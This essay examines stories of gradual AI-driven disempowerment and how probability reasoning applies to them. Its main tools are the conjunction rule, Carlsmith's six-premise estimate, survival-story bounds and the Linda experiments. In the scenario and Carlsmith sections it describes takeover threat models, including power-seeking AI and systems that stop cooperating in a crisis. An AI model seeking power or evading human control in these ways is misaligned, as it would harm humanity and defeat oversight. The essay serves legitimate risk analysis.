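# Plausibility and Probability in Stories of Slow AI-Driven Decline

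## What stories of slow AI-driven decline claim, and what is in dispute

Gradual disempowerment is the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Writers on AI risk use the idea to describe a catastrophe in which people hand over work and decisions because they benefit from doing so, and after some years or decades can no longer change the direction of their societies. It involves no coup, war or machine that escapes its makers. Nobody has seen such a process run to its end, so the literature consists largely of stories about how it could happen. Three of these stories, published between 2019 and 2025, differ in what drives the decline and how it ends.

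### Three stories

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states now serve human wants tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. Labour receives about 60% of US gross domestic product, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a harmful ideology needs living followers. The paper suggests that this need for people may matter more than deliberate steering, and that its importance is hard to see because these systems have always needed people.

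AI then removes that need. A firm that insists on human oversight of its decisions loses ground to a competitor that delegates them to AI. AI workers can work without rest, their owners can copy them for the price of computing power, and they are exempt from most of the taxes and rules that apply to human employment. Employers and young people stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which hastens the replacement. For a while, output grows, and people may live well on capital income or state payments while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people in an apparently wealthy economy struggle to afford necessities.

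Culture and the state follow a similar course. AI companions, tutors and therapists are more patient than people usually are with one another, and AI systems come to write, select and even consume most cultural works. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken along with them, but machines can keep it going. Governments draw their revenue from AI profits instead of their citizens' work, and so come to resemble oil states that can neglect their populations. Automated police and armies replace people who might have refused an order. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the law is. Fixing one problem makes another worse. For example, when the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. By the end of the story, humans cannot control resources or influence events,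 and they may die out.

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) attributes the decline to machine learning being good at pursuing goals that people can measure over a short period, when many things people want are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than to increase their actual control over resources. In this scenario, institutions therefore use AI to pursue proxies, which over time stop reflecting what people wanted. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to use their money for some purpose are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded. Police forces create a false sense of security and hide their own failures.

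For a time people notice these problems and correct the proxies. As the systems grow more complicated, correcting the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand the work to AI that again pursues something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since many really are getting richer. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper" and writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Only the first part of his post tells this slow story. In the second part the ending is sudden, as AI systems that seek influence for themselves stop cooperating during a crisis.

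In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes that some existential risks are "accumulative". Existential risks are possible outcomes in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. In the accumulative kind, lesser disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her example, set in 2040, is a "perfect storm" that she labels MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this story, forged video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control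 over 70% of the world's wealth. An American-led bloc and a China-centred one run separate financial and technical systems.

None of these troubles would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may be beyond repair.

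### How slow decline differs from takeover

Takeover stories have one protagonist. In the best-known one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, engineers give a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips. The system eliminates humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain matter it could use. Kasirzadeh calls risks of this kind "decisive". She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than as several events that are bad in combination.

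In the slow stories, no AI system has to plan anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that the AIs in the paper's scenario need not disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude. Each step happens because somebody wants it. A company gains on its competitors, a government gets higher tax revenue and less petty corruption, and a lonely person finds a companion who never tires of listening. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies ways AI could cause disaster, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

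The harm in these stories has no obvious date. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time when people die from the earlier time when humanity has no way out left, and he suspects that the loss of a way out is at least partly gradual. Kasirzadeh's story is a partial exception, because the attack on the power grids happens on a particular day. Yet in her account even a modest shock could bring down a society that years of smaller damage had made fragile, so some of the harm comes before the attack.

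"Slow" is also relative here. Mowshowitz reports the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that the process could take 5 to 10 years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Christiano granted in replies to comments on the post that the period he describes might look brief to an onlooker.

### Scenario, forecast, outcome and path

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, including the causes and order of events. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, remark that people in the field dispute many aspects of scenario planning but not the usefulness of scenarios. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. The same sentences can serve as either. Kasirzadeh presents her perfect storm as a thought experiment, which makes it a scenario. Kulveit and colleagues, who themselves write of a "substantial risk", quote AI researcher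 Andrew Critch's forecast of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

An outcome is the end state of a story, and a path is one sequence of steps towards it. Kulveit and colleagues and Christiano describe much the same outcome, in which humanity can no longer steer its future. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path through institutions that stop needing people, while Christiano's path runs through targets that stop tracking what people want. Doubt about one path only partly weakens the case for the outcome, since other paths may lead there. Christiano writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but he still expects things to go badly if machine learning routinely produces influence-seeking systems that nobody can weed out.

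### Probability, plausibility and uncertainty

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. Hajek's (2011) encyclopedia survey lists classical, logical, subjective, frequency and propensity interpretations, of which the frequency and subjective ones matter most for stories about the future. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of cases of some kind in which a thing happens. An insurer who says that a house of a certain type has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year has counted how many such houses burned down in the past. On the subjective interpretation, a probability is how confident someone is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critch's 50% can only be subjective, since we have no set of past civilisations that built advanced AI and whose failures we could count.

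Degrees of belief are still subject to rules. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives two minimal demands on a rational believer: that the numbers satisfy the axioms of probability, and that the believer revises them when new evidence arrives. The revision uses conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The notation P(A | B) reads "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

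P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Someone who assigns A the probability P(A) before seeing evidence E should assign it P(A | E) afterwards. Critch's forecast also implies a conditional probability. Let B be the fatal loss of control he describes, and let A be the claim that it happens between 2030 and 2040. He gives B a probability of 0.5, and A and B together a probability of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives P(A | B) = 0.8, so he is 80% confident that the loss of control will happen in that decade if it happens at all.

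Some of these stories are conditional, and a reader who overlooks the condition can badly misread them. Christiano wrote his post to describe what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. Asked about it in the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A reader can therefore find his account of failure convincing without learning how probable failure is. Several of the core claims that Kulveit and colleagues make are also conditional, such as the claim that if institutions come to rely less on human labour, people will find it harder to keep them in line.

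Plausibility is looser than probability. Calling a scenario plausible means judging that it could happen, given what is known about how the world works, and doesn't require a numerical estimate. For example, it is plausible that a particular lottery ticket will win, but very improbable. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, ask for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". Scenario planners have long associated plausibility and probability with rival schools, a division that Ramírez and Selin (2014) try to soften in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*.

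In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight further distinguished "risk", which people can measure, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. Businesses can spread losses over many ventures and treat them as a regular cost when they know the odds, as insurers do, but they have no odds to work with under uncertainty in Knight's sense. Writers on AI do not follow his usage, so the phrase "existential risk" does not imply that anyone has measured its probability. Kasirzadeh lists four current meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity.

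### The dispute

Critics of slow-decline stories worry that readers mistake a good story for a likely one. A coherent chain of causes is easy to follow and remember, and each added detail can make the story feel more real, although by the conjunction rule added detail can never make it more probable. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, feared that one vivid story would stick in readers' minds until it seemed the main or only danger from AI, and he doubted that any single story could cover most of the probability. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, considers the stories by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues unlikely to unfold as written because they leave out organised resistance. The natural remedy for this worry is to state a probability. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009), a review of both positions, reports the argument that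 planners can and should attach probabilities to scenarios if these are Bayesian, meaning degrees of belief that openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement. An author who commits to a figure, such as 5% or 50%, tells readers how seriously to take the story, and they can then ask for the reasons.

Their opponents answer that such a number would be false precision. There are no past cases to count, and probabilities that add up to 1 require a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody can write for a distant and open future; planners at the oil company Shell left probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s for this reason. Kasirzadeh, who takes no side between numerical and descriptive methods, notes that data on unprecedented risks are scarce or unreliable and that threats with so many parts are hard to quantify. For opponents of such numbers, scenarios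 are useful without probabilities. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues advise organisations to stop trying to predict and to develop several plausible scenarios so that they cope better with uncertainty. Millett reports a related argument, that managers should treat all their scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. There is a further reason to describe scenarios of slow decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect harms that people "cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance", and someone has to describe such a harm before anyone can look for signs of it.

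## What added detail does to the probability of a story

Adding a detail to a story lowers its probability less when the rest of the story makes that detail likely. The probability of the outcome has to be judged separately, because an unlikely story can lead to a likely outcome.

### The conjunction rule and the chain rule

The conjunction rule follows from two basic assumptions about probability: no probability is negative, and the probabilities of alternatives that exclude each other add up. Let A be the claim that in 2050 governments get most of their revenue from AI companies, and let B be the claim that voters have by then lost most of their influence over policy. In every future where A is true, B is either true or false, so

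P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) cannot be greater than P(A). Swapping the letters shows that it cannot be greater than P(B) either. P(A and B) equals P(A) only when the probability of A without B is zero. Adding a detail therefore makes a story less probable unless the rest of the story already guarantees that detail.

The chain rule, which is the definition of conditional probability rearranged, gives the size of the loss:

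P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

For a third claim C, one treats "A and B" as a single claim and repeats the step:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each step added to a story multiplies the story's probability by the probability of that step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. If A has a probability of 30%, and B has a probability of 50% given A, the probability of both is 15%.

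Two claims are independent if the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability that both are true only if they are independent. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of a paediatrician who multiplied in this way to find the probability of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, although a first crib death may affect the probability of a second.

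### An eight-step story of decline

Here is an invented story of slow decline in eight steps:

1. AI systems can do most office work for less than people charge.
2. Employers replace most of their office staff.
3. Wages shrink to a small share of national income.
4. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies.
5. Officials leave most drafting of laws and most routine decisions to AI.
6. Politicians stop responding to voters whose work and taxes they no longer need.
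7. Countries that try to reverse the change fall behind and give up.
8. People permanently lose the ability to change the direction of their societies.

Suppose someone gives each of the story's eight steps a probability of 80% and treats the steps as independent. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. This person should consider the whole story unlikely, even though they consider every step likely.

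Independence is a poor assumption here. A government whose citizens no longer earn wages has to tax something else, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Suppose the steps share a cause, such as whether governments can agree to limit competition between companies and countries, and there is a 50% chance that they can. Each step has a probability of 95% if they can't and 65% if they can, and the steps are otherwise independent. Someone who doesn't know whether governments can agree should still give each step 80%, the average of 95% and 65%. But the whole story has a probability of 0.95⁸, about 66%, if they can't agree and 0.65⁸, about 3%, if they can. The average is about 35%, twice the earlier result.

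The difference arises because each completed step is evidence about which kind of world this is. Once the first step happens, a competitive world becomes more probable than a cooperative one, which makes the second step more probable too. After seven steps, the world is almost certainly competitive.

| Steps completed | Probability so far, steps independent | Probability so far, shared cause | Probability of the latest step given the earlier ones, shared cause |
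|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 66% | 83% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| 8 | 17% | 35% | 93% |

Each step still lowers the story's probability, as the conjunction rule requires, but by less than if the steps were independent. If the steps always happened together or not at all, the whole story would have a probability of 80%. Dependence can also make the story less probable. If mass unemployment provoked the organised resistance that Jedlička finds missing from such stories, the later steps would become less probable once the earlier ones had happened, and the total could fall below 17%. If we know only that each of eight steps has a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole story could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

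### The story, its outcome and the reader's belief

People who argue about how likely a story of decline is may mean the probability of the exact story, the probability of its outcome by any path, or how strongly a reader is justified in believing in the outcome after learning of a path they had not considered. An argument about one of these may have no bearing on the others.

By the chain rule, a story with many uncertain details is unlikely to happen exactly as told. In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky advises readers to ask of each detail how anyone could know it. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China breaks an arms-control agreement, the reader should ask why it has to be China. Experiments suggest that such details can make a story seem more probable, and Yudkowsky wants people to feel each one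 as a burden instead. One reader of the essay objected that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean that "something like this will happen", and seldom that exactly this will. They include details because many people find an abstract warning hard to grasp. The objection is fair, but the same reader admitted that some people will mistake the invented details for the claim itself.

"Something like this" is a claim about an outcome that can come about in several ways. Yudkowsky similarly contrasts an event that happens "for any reason" with one that happens for a particular reason. If no two paths to the outcome can both occur, its probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose the eight-step story has a probability of 17%, a path through manipulated public opinion has 8%, and a sudden takeover has 5%. If these are the only paths, the probability that people permanently lose control is 30%,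 though each path is unlikely. If two paths can occur together, one has to subtract the probability that both occur to avoid counting it twice.

Any fully specified future is improbable. If someone answers fifty independent yes-or-no questions about the world in 2050, and is rightly 90% confident in each answer, the probability that all fifty are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Every other set of answers is even less probable, yet one set will turn out to be true. A detailed history in which people keep control of AI is improbable for the same reason as one in which they lose it, so a story's low probability doesn't count against its outcome. To argue against the outcome, a critic has to find something that lowers the combined probability of every path to it. For example, if every path requires AI that can replace most human workers, and the probability of such AI is 60%, the outcome's probability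 is at most 60%.

The reader's belief is harder to pin down, because a story may teach them no new facts about the world and only make them notice a possibility they had missed. Suppose two readers had thought only of sudden takeover and gave it 10%. Both then read a story of slow decline, judge that this path has a probability of 5%, and see no overlap with takeover. The first reader had assigned no probability to paths they had not thought of, and should raise their total from 10% to 15%. The second had assigned 5% to such paths, so their total was already 15%. If they think the slow path is most of what they had been missing, they should leave the total about where it is. The justified change depends on how probable the new path is and how much probability the reader had already assigned to paths they had not thought of, not on how vivid or well told the story was.

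### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each one a probability assuming the earlier premises are true, as the chain rule requires.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
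| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
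| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers to hold the figures "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks they convey his best guess better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and help people see where they disagree.

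Carlsmith warns that the method may distort the answer. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. The number of premises may also affect the result, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90%, for example, will give a probability of at most 53% to an argument with six premises and at most 12% to one with twenty, even if both make the same case. But an author who uses very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

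To test for this, Carlsmith reformulated the argument with three premises: suitable AI systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity to a catastrophic degree (20%). The probabilities again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would have different people estimate each version without seeing the other.

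He also points out that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For instance, researchers might build AI systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and those systems might then seek power. The product is thus a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises. Even with this addition, the estimate doesn't cover catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power. Most of the slow stories fall outside it, since they don't require an AI system to seek power. Carlsmith's 5% therefore covers a different set of paths from gradual disempowerment.

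One of his remaining doubts is that the general picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type usually turn out wrong. This doubt goes beyond the conjunction rule because it rests on how accurate such visions have been in the past. It could justify a lower estimate, but a critic who has already multiplied the premises' probabilities together should not lower the result again just because the argument has many parts.

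### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to the practice of multiplying together the probabilities of a list of stages. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures Trump had at best a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he won the nomination.

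The entry allows that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate in advance. Silver's more likely mistake was underestimating Trump's chances in the later stages if he passed the early ones. If Trump passed the first four stages, Silver's picture of Republican voters was wrong, so the last two should have looked much easier. The eight-step story with a shared cause works the same way. Once seven steps have happened, the eighth has a probability of 93%, and someone who uses 80% for every step will get 17% when the correct answer is 35%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities don't adjust them enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it.

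He also complains that people overlook alternative routes, so that not every listed stage has to happen, and that they favour middling probabilities. With enough stages, they can then make almost anything look improbable, including things that actually happen. A sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

Yudkowsky cited a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. In the post, Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none that mattered. He had also wanted cryonics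 to work, and would have signed up if the estimate had passed a threshold he set beforehand. He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier steps as vividly as if one had seen them happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman still defends the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step separately, and he says this works much better than guessing at the whole question at once. The comparison supports his case only partly, because a business can count how many people completed each step last month, but nobody can count how often societies have regained control after handing their laws to AI. On the other hand, two examples, one of them an election that surprised many people, are thin evidence that the method generally fails. Neither writer disputes the chain rule, which is a theorem. They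 disagree about whether people can accurately estimate the probabilities it requires.

A recent exchange about AI shows how hard this is to settle. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated a 2.6% probability of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems could then defeat humanity. He knew of the alleged fallacy and denied committing it. He argued that in Silver's case, passing the early stages makes the later ones very likely, whereas better methods could quite possibly succeed even if ordinary training fails.

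Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that saying "conditional on the earlier stages" does not make the numbers conditional. He objected most to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step. As a parody, he gave humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which yields a 63% probability that it kills everyone. The method tends to lower the probability of whatever requires every stage to succeed, which in this case is survival, so it does not inherently favor reassuring conclusions.

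A shared cause matters in this example too. Suppose that in half of possible worlds the yearly chance of survival is 99.9%, and in the other half it is 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the probability of destruction within a century drops to about 47%, because a world that has survived for decades is probably one of the safer ones.

Harms also thinks that the five stages leave out some ways to lose, including gradual disempowerment, and recommends Christiano's post for an account of it. Even if all five of the blogger's numbers were right, his 2.6% would be the probability of only one family of paths, and a reader could not use it to dismiss the slow ones.

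### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question around and ask how humanity might escape destruction. They start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise fails, which can happen in four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
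- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Doom happens only if all four safeguards fail. Its probability is the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that, and so on through alignment and oversight. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The result depends heavily on these estimates. Cappelen and his co-authors also calculate that the probability is about 66% if each safeguard has only a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

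They think the strongly optimistic figures are hard to defend because each survival story faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would need the agreement of countries that all stand to gain from breaking it. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the probability of doom at or below 5%.

This method does not require a story about how the destruction happens. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of destruction by any path, whether weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. They also argue that the method corrects an imbalance in the debate, because critics find it easy to call a story of destruction speculative but may not notice that their own expectation of survival rests on equally speculative stories.

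In his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung replies that the method is likely to overstate the probability of doom because its list of survival stories may be incomplete. He describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to human goals and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there without a plateau in AI progress, alignment of all the systems, or human oversight in the usual sense. The calculation wrongly counts the chance of each omitted survival story as part of the chance of doom.

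Estimates like Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness. They are based on a list of conditions that together lead to doom, so they miss any doom that comes about without those conditions. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the probability of doom and destruction stories give a lower bound, and he recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

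Both methods multiply the chances that a series of things goes badly. Their estimates err in different directions because of what each list may leave out. But the estimates are bounds only if the numbers used are sound. If Carlsmith's probabilities for his premises are too high, the true risk could be below his 5%.

Adding a fifth item called "all other ways to survive" would make the list complete, but Dung thinks this solves nothing, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. Even a path that falls under an existing heading affects an estimate only once somebody has explicitly considered it. The same is true of paths to decline, so a good story of slow decline may justify a higher estimate of that risk if it describes a path the reader hadn't considered, and a good story of recovery may justify a lower one.

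In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add a world of many competing AI systems to the list. They doubt that the overestimate is large. Someone who wants to know whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will rarely be wrong because of a reason they left out. But people know why guests miss parties from having been to many. They have no comparable experience of societies surviving superhuman AI, so the comparison gives little support to the claim that the list is nearly complete.

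In another commentary, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised a further difficulty, which is that harm can build up slowly. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their framework can include such cases because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over several centuries, they would count that as doom and not as a technical plateau. Their definition of survival makes it harder to apply the method to gradual disempowerment. They say humanity fails to survive if people lose the autonomy to make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems hold political control and still leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Kulveit and colleagues could already consider that second world one of disempowerment, so the probability that humans lose their influence could be higher than an upper bound on doom as Cappelen and colleagues define it.

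## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy and the disputes over them

The conjunction rule limits which combinations of probabilities can be right, but people often break it when they judge by intuition. The standard evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe dozens of problems that they gave to more than 3,000 people. They designed the problems to provoke errors, so the error rates they report are not estimates of how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

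### The Linda problem

In the best-known problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.

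Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the longer statement higher. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, which they call representativeness, and that Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. When another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person of each kind, their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the average rankings by probability. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

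They then tried to make the error harder to make. They gave 142 students only the two crucial statements and asked which was more probable, and 85% still chose the longer one. They rewrote the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. They also showed students an argument for each answer. The argument for the shorter statement was that some bank tellers are not feminists and Linda could be one of them. Almost two thirds preferred the argument for the longer one, that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller.

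Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the statements on a scale. Medical knowledge did not prevent the error among 103 hospital doctors who ranked the symptoms that a patient might have. In one case, the patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the rankings placed an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers pointed out the error to another group of doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

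### Causes and forecasts

The error can also arise without resemblance. In another problem, participants read that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They had to say which is more probable, that he has had at least one heart attack, or that he has had at least one heart attack and is over 55. The problem included no character sketch, but 58% of 115 undergraduates chose the longer statement. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the link between age and heart attacks. To test this explanation, they changed the longer statement to say that Mr F. has had a heart attack and that an unrelated Mr G. is over 55. The share of errors fell to 29%.

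A motive can have the same effect as a physical cause. Participants read about Mr P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who is under police investigation. Half ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and half ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The added motive excludes revenge, self-defence and every other reason for the killing. Yet 50% of those given the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those given no motive. In several problems of this type, the effect appeared when the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and was not the first thing that came to mind.

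The experiments closest to stories about AI concern forecasts. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul did the same. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. In each group, some people judged an outcome on its own, and others judged it together with a possible cause. The students judged the flood below, and the congress participants judged the break between the United States and the Soviet Union. The averages are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

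| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for the cause and the outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| A complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

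The professionals judged the diplomatic break more than three times as probable when it came with an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to estimate how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are to occur. That first estimate then serves as an anchor, pulling the final estimate towards it. A break in relations looks quite likely if Soviet troops have just entered Poland, and people give too little weight to the small chance of an invasion.

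A story of slow decline can lead readers to the same mistake. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that wages collapse by 2050, a 70% chance that voters lose their influence if wages collapse, and a 5% chance that they lose it if wages do not. The probability that wages collapse and voters lose influence is 14%. The probability that voters lose influence, with or without a wage collapse, is 18%. If the reader estimates the probability of the two-step story by starting from 70% and adjusting only as far as 40%, their estimate is more than twice the probability that voters lose influence at all.

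Resemblance can also make a story of decline convincing, as when powerful technology companies behave the way a reader already expects. But these stories consist largely of causal links. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, for example, governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes have less reason to listen to citizens. Each step gives a reason to expect the next, and many readers will not have thought of the connection. An added motive made Mr P.'s crime seem more probable under these same conditions.

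The experiments do not imply that readers of such stories overestimate the danger as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by imagining scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example of the second kind is the failure of a careful plan. If people could permanently lose control of their societies in dozens of improbable ways, a reader thinking of one good story might overestimate its probability and still underestimate the total probability of losing control.

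### What reduced the errors

Small changes to the question helped a great deal in some problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. They then tried three changes:

- They also asked for the percentage of men over 55 before asking about the combination. Errors fell to 31%.
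- They said that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many fitted each description. Errors fell to 25%.
- They did both. Errors fell to 11%.

Their explanation is that a question about 100 men leads people to picture individuals, which makes it easy to see that every man over 55 who has had a heart attack is also one of the men who have had heart attacks. Questions about percentages or properties are less likely to make people picture individuals.

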